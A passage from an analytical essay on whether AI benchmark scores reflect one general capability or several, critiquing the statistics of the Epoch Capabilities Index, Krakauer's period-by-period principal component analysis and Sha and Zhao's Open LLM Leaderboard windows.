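The Epoch Capabilities Index goes further than BenchPress and gives each model a single number. The method comes from the "Rosetta Stone" paper by Ho and colleagues, who predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

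$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The equation is the item response model for single questions, applied to whole benchmarks.

The equation lets us compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A scores 50% on benchmark 1, model B scores 88% on benchmark 1 and 50% on benchmark 2, and model C scores 88% on benchmark 2. If both slopes are 1 and benchmark 1 has a difficulty of 0, then A has a capability of 0. A score of 88% means a capability 2 units above the difficulty, so B has a capability of 2. Because B scores 50% on benchmark 2, that benchmark also has a difficulty of 2, and C has a capability of 4. The equation then predicts the missing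 scores, 98% for C on benchmark 1 and 12% for A on benchmark 2.

This example would fit perfectly even if the models differed in several ways, because it has four scores and four unknowns (three capabilities and the difficulty of benchmark 2). Suppose that benchmark 1 tests maths, benchmark 2 tests coding, and B is unusually good at maths. The fit would then overestimate both the difficulty of benchmark 2 and the capability of C. The second dimension would distort the scale without making the fit any worse. Testing whether one number is enough requires models that have been scored on several benchmarks.

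Ho and colleagues dropped models with three or fewer scores. They fitted their equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the table. They had to estimate 253 separate parameters, so there were about five scores for each. When they cross-validated by hiding a tenth of the scores at a time, the root-mean-square error was about 10 percentage points. If the errors were normally distributed, the median error would be 6.7 points, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. The gap may suggest that more dimensions help, but the two studies used different data and hid different amounts of it.

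The index also predicted a measurement from outside the table. Ho and colleagues fitted a relationship between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models in METR's time-horizon data, then tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Much of this success could come from the large gap between older and newer models, which almost any overall measure would detect.

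The equation explained an average of 71% of the variance on individual benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The remaining error is partly noise, but some of it follows a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Independent noise would not be expected to vary by developer in this way. Ho and colleagues call the pattern weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code, and Google DeepMind more on tasks with images.

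Another possible second dimension is a difference between the benchmarks that developers publish results on and the ones they don't. If developers train for the benchmarks they publish results on, models should look more capable on those. The measured difference was 0.12 units, about a fifth of a year's progress, and it wasn't statistically significant. Because this was an average over all the models, it could not show whether some developers train for benchmarks more than others do.

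Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks for the public index and publishes separate versions for software engineering and maths. The scale has no natural units, so *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium) at 150. The distances between other models depend on the shape of the curve. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises this objection and compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. The Rosetta Stone results partly support the objection. A straight line with a floor at 0% and a ceiling at 100% predicted hidden scores as well as the S-shaped curve did, so the data do not show which spacing is right.

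In November 2026 Epoch moved to a Bayesian version of its Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). These estimates describe uncertainty about a model's place on the scale and don't test whether one scale is enough. A specialised model could have a narrow interval and still do far better or worse on a particular task than its index predicts. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extends the index to four numbers per model and adds human test-takers.

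### What developers use an index for

Anthropic has its own version of the index. *Epoch AI*, an outside summary of material on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the two sets, so scores on Anthropic's index are not directly comparable with Epoch's, and any special strength of the connecting models could shift one group relative to the other, as model B did in the example.

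Anthropic has used its index to check whether progress is speeding up. It fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it, within the margin of error. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also charts the index.

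Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses Epoch's index in the same way and reports that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. This kind of result needs supporting evidence, because when Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for detecting accelerations falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The index could also rise faster because developers change what they train for, if their new priorities happen to match the benchmarks in it.

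In the debate over limits on AI development, Kaplan compares trends in the index with trends in pretraining loss, which he still considers an excellent research tool. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts also include three unreleased models, and that the one from November 2026 scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

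The index can detect gains that don't show up in loss, but it can't show which abilities improved. A ten-point rise could come from moderate improvement everywhere or a large improvement in coding alone. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track two more specific things alongside overall capability: how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Large misses behind a good average

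Predictions with a small median error can still include many large misses. Suppose the scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, and a few factors explain 90% of the variance. The remaining 10% leaves errors with a standard deviation of √0.10 × 20 = 6.3 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the median error is 4.3 points, about as good as BenchPress, but one prediction in twenty is wrong by more than 12 points. The Rosetta Stone equation explains an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Under the same assumptions, that would make one prediction in twenty wrong by more than 21 points.

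The misses can also be concentrated in one ability. If five of 133 benchmarks tested something unrelated to all the others, they would contribute under 4% of the scores in a complete table, so a predictor could get all five badly wrong and still have an excellent median error. Developers mostly publish results on maths, coding, knowledge and agentic tasks, so an ability outside these areas has little influence on the number of factors that predicts best.

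Prediction error varies even more between individual models. In the BenchPress data, it was about 40 times as large for the hardest model to predict as for the easiest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that the method is unreliable for a model whose strengths and weaknesses are unlike those of any other model in the table. That may be exactly the model a buyer or safety evaluator needs to test.

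Some of the risk of error can be estimated in advance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second predictor to estimate each BenchPress prediction's error from the amount of related data and how much different prediction methods disagreed. Among the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.83 points. They suggest using such ratings to decide which benchmarks still need to be run.

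## Dimensionality across release dates, 2019 to 2025

Convergence and diversification are both claims about change, so the most direct test is to compare models released at different times on the same benchmarks. Krakauer does this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and makes the most direct case for diversification. "G" is the paper's name for the first principal component. Krakauer argues that language models were most alike around 2023, when every developer was training larger models on more data, and that they have been specialising since.

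The score matrix covers models from GPT-2 in February 2019 to releases in December 2025, and most of the scores come from developers' own reports. Many scores are missing, so only 22 models have scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, and 19 of those also have one on GPQA Diamond. Of the 22 models, 15 date from March 2023 to September 2024, so most of the study's evidence on dimensionality comes from nineteen months of the almost seven years it covers.

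### Four periods

Krakauer divides the timeline into four periods, based on the main way developers were improving their models, and runs a separate principal component analysis for each. The table shows the results for the four-benchmark battery. The participation ratios are calculated from the published eigenvalues and variance shares. The last column gives the approximate ratio expected from four unrelated benchmarks with the same number of models.

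| Period | Models | First-component share | Participation ratio | Ratio if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (February 2019 to February 2023) | 3 | 79% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2023 (March 2023 to March 2024) | 8 | 92% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Mid-2024 (April to September 2024) | 7 | 80% | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning (from September 2024) | 4 | 64% | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The shares rise and then fall, as the paper's title says, but the rise depends on an early period with only three models. Three models can differ along at most two dimensions, and their ratio of 1.5 is about what unrelated benchmarks would give, so the early figure can't show that the general factor was weaker before 2023.

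The reasoning period has the same problem. With four models, four unrelated benchmarks would give a ratio of about 2.0, and the observed ratio is 1.9. Four models are too few to distinguish unrelated benchmarks from moderately correlated ones, so this ratio doesn't show that the benchmarks had become unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small for parallel analysis and calls the two-factor structure a descriptive observation.

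The paper nevertheless interprets the second component in this period as a contrast between "depth of search" (MATH and GPQA) and "breadth of recall" (MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval). This would separate models such as o1, which reason at length before answering, from models that rely more on what they learned in training. The distinction is plausible, but GPQA was not among the four benchmarks used to compute the component.

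The second eigenvalues in the paper's table, 1.24 for the early period and 1.88 for the reasoning period, are also too large. Both are above the Kaiser rule's threshold of 1. With three models, only two eigenvalues can be above zero, so if the first accounts for 79% of a total variance of 4, the second must be about 0.84, not 1.24.

The likely cause is a mismatch in the software. Some programs divide by the number of models, $n$, when they rescale the scores, but by $n-1$ when they compute the eigenvalues. This multiplies every eigenvalue by $n/(n-1)$, which is 1.5 for three models and 1.33 for four. Dividing by this factor gives 0.83 for the early period and 1.41 for the reasoning period. It also changes the two middle periods from 0.28 and 0.49 to 0.24 and 0.42, which match the paper's appendix. The mismatch doesn't affect the shares because the factor cancels out.

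After the correction, only the reasoning period still has a second eigenvalue above 1, as the Kaiser rule requires. This is weak evidence for a second factor. With four models, only three eigenvalues can be nonzero, and they sum to 4, so the second will often exceed 1 by chance.

### From 92% to 77%

Krakauer repeats the remaining comparison, between the 2023 and mid-2024 periods, using seven models from each. This version adds GPQA Diamond, for a total of five benchmarks.

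| | 2023 | Mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 59% | 80% |
| First-component share | 92% | 77% |
| Participation ratio | 1.19 | 1.62 |

Both ratios are well below 3.0, the value for five unrelated benchmarks and seven models, so there was a strong general factor in both periods. Krakauer argues that the factor's decline reflects real divergence between models. The paper's suggested causes are mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each piece of text), reasoning chains, tools and extra training on code.

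With only seven models per period, correlations can vary a lot by chance. If the true correlation between two benchmarks is 0.80, the correlation in a sample of seven models can easily be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.97. Averaging over all ten pairs of benchmarks reduces this variation, but less than it would if each pair's correlation were calculated from different models.

The published eigenvalues allow a rough test. The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the average of the other four was about 43 in the 2023 period and about 14 in mid-2024, a fall of 1.1 in its natural logarithm. If the scores are normally distributed and all the benchmarks correlate equally, the standard error of that difference is about 1.0. A change at least this large, in either direction, would then occur about a quarter of the time even if the ratio had not changed among models in general.

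The 2023 period also lasted thirteen months, while the later one lasted six. When newer models are better at everything, all the correlations rise, so improvement over time would have raised the 2023 share more. Krakauer says that this improvement can't explain the decline, because there is almost no time trend within a six-month period. But the paper's own trend lines show MATH scores rising by 34 points a year, which is 37 points over thirteen months and 17 over six.

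A shorter period will usually have a narrower range of ability, and range restriction alone could explain the whole change. With five benchmarks, a ratio of 1.19 corresponds to correlations of about 0.895, and a ratio of 1.62 to about 0.72. Suppose that in 2023 general ability accounted for 0.895 of the variance on each benchmark and something specific to the benchmark accounted for the other 0.105. If the spread in general ability then shrank to 55% of its former width and nothing else changed, its variance would fall to 0.895 × 0.55² = 0.27. The correlation would be

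$$\frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.105} = 0.72$$

The spread could plausibly have shrunk that much, though this calculation does not prove it. The mid-2024 period was 46% as long as the 2023 period, which included both GPT-4 and the weakest of the 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat. Those two are 58 points apart on Krakauer's scale for the first component, which runs from 0 for the weakest model to 100 for the strongest. The ratio also rose when Wang dropped the lower-scoring half of a leaderboard. Epoch AI warns that Fiction.liveBench results cover only models released since December 2024, and that benchmarks may rank some models differently in such a narrow window.

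The smaller eigenvalues also fit this explanation. If only the spread in general ability shrank, the other components would account for more of the variance, but their sizes relative to one another would stay the same. In 2023, the second component captured 51% of the variance left over after the first, and in mid-2024 it captured 50%. A new way for models to differ would probably have changed that figure, although with seven models the match could be a coincidence.

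Saturation may have contributed too. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best score on each benchmark over time and estimated that MMLU would level off at 94% and GPQA Diamond at 92%. Noise matters more near a ceiling, and with an average score of 80% in mid-2024, the easier benchmarks were probably already affected.

The correlation between benchmarks depends on how large their shared variance is relative to the variance specific to each one, so it falls if the shared variance shrinks or the specific variance grows. Only growth in the specific variance would mean that models were becoming more varied. Distinguishing these two causes requires both variances in percentage points for each period, preferably from benchmarks that are far from saturated.

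### Removing the time trend

Krakauer also detrended the whole data set by fitting a straight line for each benchmark that predicts a model's score from its release date, then replacing each score with its distance above or below the line. The lines explained between 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond.

| Battery | Models | Share before | Share after | Mean correlation after |
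|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 benchmarks | 22 | 93% | 81% | 0.75 |
| 5 benchmarks | 19 | 90% | 77% | 0.71 |

All the correlations were still positive after detrending, and the first component still passed parallel analysis. Models that are unusually good at maths for their release date are also unusually good at coding and science. Improvement over time therefore doesn't fully explain the general factor.

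The size of the drop shows roughly how much of the general factor comes from the trend. The paper compares the detrended mean of 0.71 with 0.82, but the 0.82 is from a different battery of eight benchmarks. For the five benchmarks here, a first-component share of 90% with nearly equal weights implies a mean correlation of about 0.875. By the same formula as for model size, release date would have to explain 57% of the variance on every benchmark to lower that to 0.71. That percentage is within the range Krakauer reports, and it means release date accounts for about two thirds of the variance the benchmarks share.

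The detrended share of 77% describes the whole data set and not just its most recent part, because the 19 models include all seven from the 2023 period. But Krakauer treats it as the current state of the field, and takes its match with the mid-2024 share as confirmation that the decline was real.

Detrending also lowers the share for a reason unrelated to diversification. Like range restriction, it narrows the spread in general ability but leaves benchmark-specific differences in place. Removing the trend from a fixed set of 19 models lowered the share from 90% to 77%. Going from a thirteen-month period to a six-month one, which removes part of the trend, lowered it from 92% to 77%. Because the two drops are similar, the second may have largely the same cause as the first. Detrending the scores within each period first would make the comparison fairer, but seven models are hardly enough for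 that.

*One Capability or Many?*, a study of newer models, also found that release date accounts for a large part of the general factor, about half its variance. It made the same adjustment for 96 model configurations in a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard (a model run at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations). The adjustment lowered the general factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points. With one row per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the adjustment.

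The same study also adjusted for release date and training compute together, using the 58 models whose training compute was known. The share fell by 9.3 points, less than the 16.5 points for release date alone. This is surprising, because two predictors together remove at least as much variance from each benchmark as either does alone. It suggests that the share is unstable in samples of this size.

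*One Capability or Many?* also cautions against treating the time trend as noise. The trend includes real progress, because newer models have better data and training methods. Detrended scores help a buyer choose between models released at about the same time, but they leave out most of what changed between 2023 and 2026.

### Adding one model at a time

Krakauer also used an expanding window, starting with the earliest few models and recomputing the eigenvalues as each later model was added in order of release. On the four-benchmark battery, the first-component share stayed above 90% throughout, peaking at 95.5% around the release of Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. The decline from that peak raised the participation ratio from about 1.10 to 1.15.

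The window keeps all the old models, so the large gap between them and the newer ones continues to dominate the results. Krakauer recognises this and relies more on the separate periods and the detrended scores.

For the five-benchmark version, Krakauer reports a much larger rise in the participation ratio, from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived, and suggests that a new dimension was opening up, but the 1.9 conflicts with the rest of the paper. The last window contains all 19 models, and their published eigenvalues give a ratio of about 1.24. The discussion section gives 1.23 for the same models. A ratio of 1.9 would require a first-component share below 73%, but the reported share is 90%.

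The published eigenvalues do not support a rise to 1.9. That figure may come from an earlier, smaller version of the data. In the passage that reports it, the five-benchmark window starts in mid-2024, but in a later passage expanded GPQA coverage allows the window to start with Llama 2 70B Chat, released in July 2023.

#### The change-point test

Krakauer then tested whether the general factor changed at a particular date. The test subtracts the mean from each first-component share in the four-benchmark expanding window and keeps a running total of the differences. If the shares fluctuate randomly, the total stays near zero. If they are mostly above the mean before some date and mostly below it afterward, or the reverse, the total moves far from zero and changes direction at that date. The total was farthest from zero in early 2024, and only 0.4% of 10,000 random reorderings of the shares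 produced a deviation at least as large. For the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second, fewer than 0.1% of reorderings did.

These p-values are much too small. Each window contains all the models from the previous one plus one more, so neighbouring values are similar. The running average of coin tosses drifts in the same way, even though the coin never changes. Shuffling the values destroys this smoothness, so almost any expanding-window sequence will look unusual next to its shuffled versions. Krakauer notes that successive windows overlap and that the test does not distinguish a time trend from a structural change. A better test would shuffle the models' release dates and rebuild all the windows each time.

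Even if the change were real, it would be weak evidence for diversification. The ratio of eigenvalues changed most when GPT-4-era models entered the window, rising from about 12 to 28, and it then fell only to 24.

#### The rotation test

The first component's weights could change, for example toward science and away from coding, even if its share of the variance stayed the same. Krakauer measured such changes as the angle between the weights before and after each model was added. With four benchmarks, the angle never exceeded 0.57 degrees. With five, most additions rotated the weights by between 1 and 3 degrees, but adding DeepSeek V3 rotated them by 6.4 degrees.

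The paper calls this "the Great Rotation" and considers it its most consequential result. In its interpretation, general ability came to mean knowledge-intensive reasoning because models could now use tools such as code interpreters for procedural work.

Krakauer's own check suggests a simpler explanation, that in a sample this small a single unusual model can have such an effect whenever it was released. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set of 19 models rotates the weights by 5.6 degrees, and removing GPT-4, which is much older, rotates them by 3.4 degrees.

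The direction of the rotation does not fit the interpretation either, because including DeepSeek V3 brings the first component closer to weighting all five benchmarks equally. With all 19 models, the five weights lie between 0.44 and 0.46, which puts the component within about 2 degrees of equal weighting. Without DeepSeek V3, it must be at least 3.6 degrees away.

The paper's other evidence for a shift away from coding is that HumanEval has a weight of only 0.20 in a six-benchmark battery. That battery adds MMLU-Pro and has complete scores for just nine models. The change in weight comes from using different benchmarks and fewer models, so it is not evidence of change over time. The data also cannot show whether tools were responsible for any shift because, as Krakauer points out, the benchmarks were designed to test models without them.

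### Is there a second factor?

Krakauer ran parallel analysis seven times, on different batteries and periods, and it never kept a second component. In six of the seven cases it could not have kept one, because the threshold for the second eigenvalue was higher than the sum of all the eigenvalues after the first, which is the most the second could have been. The table compares the threshold with that sum.

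| Models | Benchmarks | Second eigenvalue | Sum of all after the first | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All periods (22) | 4 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 1.30 |
| All periods (19) | 5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.48 |
| All periods (9) | 6 | 1.49 | 2.27 | 1.92 |
| 2023 (8) | 4 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 1.48 |
| 2023 (7) | 5 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1.79 |
| Mid-2024 (7) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 1.51 |
| Mid-2024 (7) | 5 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 1.80 |

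The six-benchmark battery is the only one with enough variance left after the first component for a second to pass. Its participation ratio, about 2.2, is the highest of the seven batteries, but it covers only nine models.

Krakauer therefore looked for further structure by removing the first component and correlating what was left. Across the five benchmarks, seven of the ten pairwise correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as evidence of trade-offs hidden by the general factor, in which improving one capability "comes at the expense of another".

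But removing the first component makes the average correlation negative whatever the data. Suppose a model is 1 standard deviation above the mean on four benchmarks and 2 above it on the fifth. Subtracting its average of 1.2 leaves −0.2 on each of the first four and +0.8 on the fifth. The model now appears weak on four benchmarks only because it did especially well on the other one.

In general, when the first component weights all $K$ benchmarks equally, each model's remaining scores add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is zero. That variance is also the sum of the $K$ separate variances and all the covariances. If every benchmark has the same remaining variance $v$ and the average correlation is $\bar r$,

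$$Kv + K(K-1)\,\bar r\,v = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar r = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

For five benchmarks, this is −0.25, almost exactly the mean of −0.24 that Krakauer found. Models with one general ability and purely random differences on each benchmark would give the same average, so Krakauer's result is not evidence of trade-offs.

The pattern around that average could still be informative. After the first component was removed, MATH correlated with GPQA Diamond at +0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval at +0.53. Krakauer calls the first pair a reasoning group and the second an execution group. Between the groups, GPQA Diamond correlated with GSM8K at −0.80 and with HumanEval at −0.68.

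The detrended scores support this grouping, and they avoid the arithmetic problem because detrending doesn't force the correlations to be negative. GSM8K and HumanEval correlated most strongly, at 0.90. MATH and GPQA correlated at 0.86, and GSM8K and GPQA correlated most weakly, at 0.47. Relative to their overall level, some models are better at hard science and maths, and others are better at short programs and school arithmetic. Difficulty could explain part of the contrast, since GSM8K and HumanEval are easier and approach their ceilings sooner.

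Krakauer also removed each middle period's own first component and checked whether the remaining pattern was the same in both periods. Across four benchmarks, four of the six pairs had the same sign in both. That is barely more than chance, because the average correlation has to be about −0.33 in each period after the removal. If two thirds of the pairs in each period were negative at random, 3.3 of the six would match on average.

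The five-benchmark results are more convincing. Eight of the ten pairs had the same sign in 2023 and mid-2024, including both pairs that were positive in 2023. If the four positive pairs in mid-2024 had been chosen at random, they would have included both of these only 13% of the time. The contrast between GSM8K and GPQA was also almost the same, at −0.74 in 2023 and −0.77 in mid-2024.

The correlation between MATH and GPQA did change a lot, falling from +0.92 to +0.13. Krakauer interprets this as the reasoning group splitting up as developers began to specialise. With seven models in each period, a rough test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the change, without correcting for having singled out this pair from ten because its change stood out.

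Some evidence suggests that models also differ along a second, smaller dimension. This contrast was already present in 2023 and was no stronger in mid-2024. A stable second dimension is compatible with Krakauer's claim that specialisation lies beneath the general factor, but not with the claim that the number of dimensions is growing.

### Models from 2026

Krakauer's comparison of periods effectively ends with the first reasoning models. Studies that include models from 2026 do not repeat the comparison on a fixed set of benchmarks, but some of their results are relevant to whether dimensionality changes with release date.

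*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond for 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026. The two benchmarks correlated at 0.72. Nine of the models also had scores on Humanity's Last Exam, and for those nine the correlation matrix of the three benchmarks had eigenvalues of 2.46, 0.42 and 0.11. The first component therefore explained 82% of the variance, and the participation ratio was 1.44. Three unrelated benchmarks scored on nine models would give a participation ratio of about 2.4.

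There was therefore still a strong general factor among these models. The correlation of 0.72 equals the typical value in Krakauer's mid-2024 period, but the two aren't comparable because the benchmarks are different and Amin's models span 21 months of rapid progress, which pushes the correlation up.

Amin also compared each model's GPQA score with the score predicted from its SWE-bench result. The two typically differed by 8 percentage points. Google's models scored 5.5 points higher than predicted on average, so they were relatively strong at science, while Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower and were relatively strong at coding.

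These differences did not grow steadily. DeepSeek's models went from 11.2 points above the line to 4.7 below it over four releases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the line, but Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.5 above it. Giving GPT-5.4 more computation when answering moved it up by 7.8 points. The balance between coding and science seems to depend on what each developer emphasises in a given release and on how the model is run. But most of the scores are self-reported, and there are few models per developer.

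By 2026, saturation had also affected this pair of benchmarks. The top five models in coding scored within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench but differed by up to 9.1 points on GPQA. Correlating the two benchmarks across these five models alone would reveal little about whether coding and science had become separate abilities.

Some claims of diversification are about which model ranks first. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes the frontier as "fragmented by task" because different models led on coding agents, computer use and abstract puzzles in August 2026. But on fourteen benchmarks with complete results, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.6% of the best available score, and either it or Claude Fable 5 had the best score on each benchmark.

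The participation ratio can be close to 1 even when different models lead on different benchmarks. When the top models are nearly equal overall, a small strength in one area, or even noise, can change which one comes first. Gaps on individual tests can also be large, and averaging over many benchmarks hides them. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%.

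*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead emphasises the general factor. It examined how the principal components of Open LLM Leaderboard scores change as training compute increases, and concluded that the improvement may come largely from "advances in a single component". This finding describes how far models move along the first component as they improve, so it does not rule out diversification.

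## Dimensionality from weaker to stronger models

Release date is only a rough guide to strength because developers release small, cheap models alongside their largest ones, so models from the same six months can span a wide range of ability. Date also tracks differences other than strength. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents (models equipped with software for working on code), Sha and Zhao found a second principal component that is unrelated to how many bugs an agent fixes. Yet when an agent from before 2025 is compared with a later one, their scores on this component show which is newer 97% of the time.

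The convergence hypothesis is about model strength, so the direct test is to sort models by score, regardless of age, and compare weaker groups with stronger ones. This also allows much larger groups, since the Open LLM Leaderboard has thousands of models, while Krakauer had seven or eight in each main period.

### Sliding windows on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard's 4,576 models by their overall score on its six benchmarks. They then computed the participation ratio for windows of 500 neighbouring models, moving up 200 places at a time. The ratio fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

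They interpret the fall as convergence, with scores on different benchmarks becoming more positively correlated as models improve. They suggest that the ratio rises again among the strongest models because developers train their best models for different things, some for reasoning and others for knowledge or following instructions.

Two checks seem to support these results. The first rescaled every benchmark to the same variance within each window to rule out ceiling effects. The downward trend became stronger, with Kendall's τ (which is −1 for a steady fall and 1 for a steady rise) going from −0.42 to −0.72. The second drew 300 models at random from the upper-middle group and 300 from the top group, 1,000 times. The ratio averaged 1.60 in the upper-middle group and 2.68 in the top group, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.81 to 1.35.

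The p-values for the trend (0.007 before rescaling and below 0.001 after) are too small, because neighbouring windows share 300 of their 500 models. The difference between the upper-middle and top groups is much too large to be sampling error, even if many of the models are near-copies. But neither the trend test nor this comparison accounts for how the groups were formed.

### Selecting on the total score

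If we keep only the models whose scores on two benchmarks add up to 120, a model that scores 70 on one must score 50 on the other, and one that scores 80 must score 40. The correlation among these models is −1, even if the two benchmarks correlate strongly across all models. With six benchmarks of similar spread, fixing the total makes the average correlation between them −0.2. The same arithmetic produced Krakauer's apparent trade-offs.

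Models within a window of 500 out of 4,576 have nearly the same overall score. If overall scores follow a bell curve, their spread within a window near the middle is only about a tenth of their spread across the whole leaderboard. The general factor therefore contributes almost no variation there, and the ratio mostly reflects how models with similar overall scores differ.

This makes it hard to interpret the ratio of 1.40 as a strong general factor. A ratio that low means the first component captures at least 71% of the variance. If that component were an average of the six benchmarks, the typical spread on each benchmark could be at most 1.2 times the spread of the average. If the 500 averages were also spread evenly over three points, scores on each benchmark would have a standard deviation of only about one point, which is less than the sampling noise on a test of 1,000 questions. The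 first component is more likely to be a contrast, in which some scores rise as others fall. The participation ratio can't distinguish a contrast from a general factor because it ignores the sign of a correlation.

The dip could appear even if the structure of abilities were the same at every level. The leaderboard's overall ratio of 1.66 and first-component share of 75.6% imply that the second component has about 17% of the variance, if the other four are equally small. If these proportions hold at every level and the overall score follows the first component, a middle window removes nearly all of the first component's variance, so the second component dominates. The top and bottom windows extend into the tails of the bell curve, so they keep about 15% of the first component's variance and have two sizeable components.

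| Window | Observed ratio | Expected from an unchanging structure |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.65 | 2.9 |
| Upper middle | 1.40 | 2.0 |
| Strongest | 2.52 | 2.9 |

The observed dip is deeper than this rough calculation predicts, so the way models with similar totals differ may still change with strength. That change would not be evidence that a general factor has become dominant, and the recovery among the strongest models is equally weak evidence of diversification.

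Weak models can also look more varied because of how they guess. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) analysed multiple-choice answers from 24 models. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the answer options, the pattern followed the letters and not the questions, and it depended on one weak model, Llama-3.2-1B. Rescaling gives all benchmarks equal weight, including those on which weak models mostly guess, which may be why it strengthened the downward trend.

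### Saturation on SWE-bench Verified

Sha and Zhao also ordered 134 agents on SWE-bench Verified by submission date. Later agents were stronger on average, with the mean share of bugs fixed rising from 25% to 66%. The participation ratio fell by 17% or 28%, depending on which of their two conflicting figures is right.

Saturation can cause such a fall. The variance of a pass/fail task is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of agents that pass. It is 0.25 when half of them pass but only 0.05 when 95% do. Because this analysis does not rescale the tasks, those that nearly every agent solves almost drop out, and fewer tasks are left to carry the variation. (In an analysis of correlations, saturation tends to raise the ratio instead.)

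To test this, Sha and Zhao picked the 70 tasks whose variance differed by less than 20% between early and late agents. On these tasks the ratio moved between 13.6 and 18.2 with no trend (τ = 0.05), so they conclude that the overall fall was at least partly an artefact. The test is reasonable but not decisive, because the 70 tasks are unusual (the ratio for all 500 is only 7.9) and their results may be noisy enough to hide a real trend.

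They also found that adding one randomly chosen early agent to the late group raised the ratio in 86% of trials, and inferred that the late agents had become too alike. But adding any model to a small group tends to raise the ratio anyway, and a weak agent restores variation on tasks that all the late agents solve. On BigCodeBench, the ratio fell from 4.9 to 2.7 as models got stronger, but this result needs the same check for saturation.

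### MATH, MuSR and mixed sizes

Combining models of different sizes can reverse the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks. Suppose two small models score 10 and 20 on one benchmark, and 20 and 10 on another. Two large models score 60 and 70 on the first, and 70 and 60 on the second. The correlation is −1 within each size but 0.92 across all four models, because the gap between small and large models is much larger than the differences within each size.

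Sha and Zhao use this effect, known as Simpson's paradox, to explain why MATH and MuSR correlated at about +0.5 across the whole leaderboard but at −0.64 (95% interval −0.71 to −0.54) among the 188 mostly well-known models that had public scores on every subtask.

Judging by their own figures, size alone does not explain the reversal. Controlling for parameter count hardly changed the correlation among the 188 models and left the correlation on the full leaderboard positive. They also found a positive correlation in all seven subgroups of the full leaderboard that they checked, some of them defined by size. Among the 188, by contrast, it was −0.68 for models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 for larger ones. The correlation for models of similar size therefore changes sign depending on which list they come from.

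The way the 188 models were selected must affect the correlation, but it isn't clear how. If they were just better than average, range restriction could turn +0.5 into −0.64 only by shrinking the spread in the two benchmarks' combined score to 27% of its former width. A preference for famous models seems unlikely to shrink it that much. The list may also contain an unusual mix of maths specialists and generalists. Sha and Zhao advise people choosing among models of 14 to 35 billion parameters to expect those that score higher on MATH to score lower on MuSR. I would not rely on that advice outside the original list.

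### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Psychologists have debated a similar question about people for almost a century. In 1927 Spearman proposed that mental tests correlate less strongly among more able people, so general ability explains less of the variation in their scores. This became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If it held for AI models, benchmark scores would have a higher effective dimensionality among stronger models than among weaker ones.

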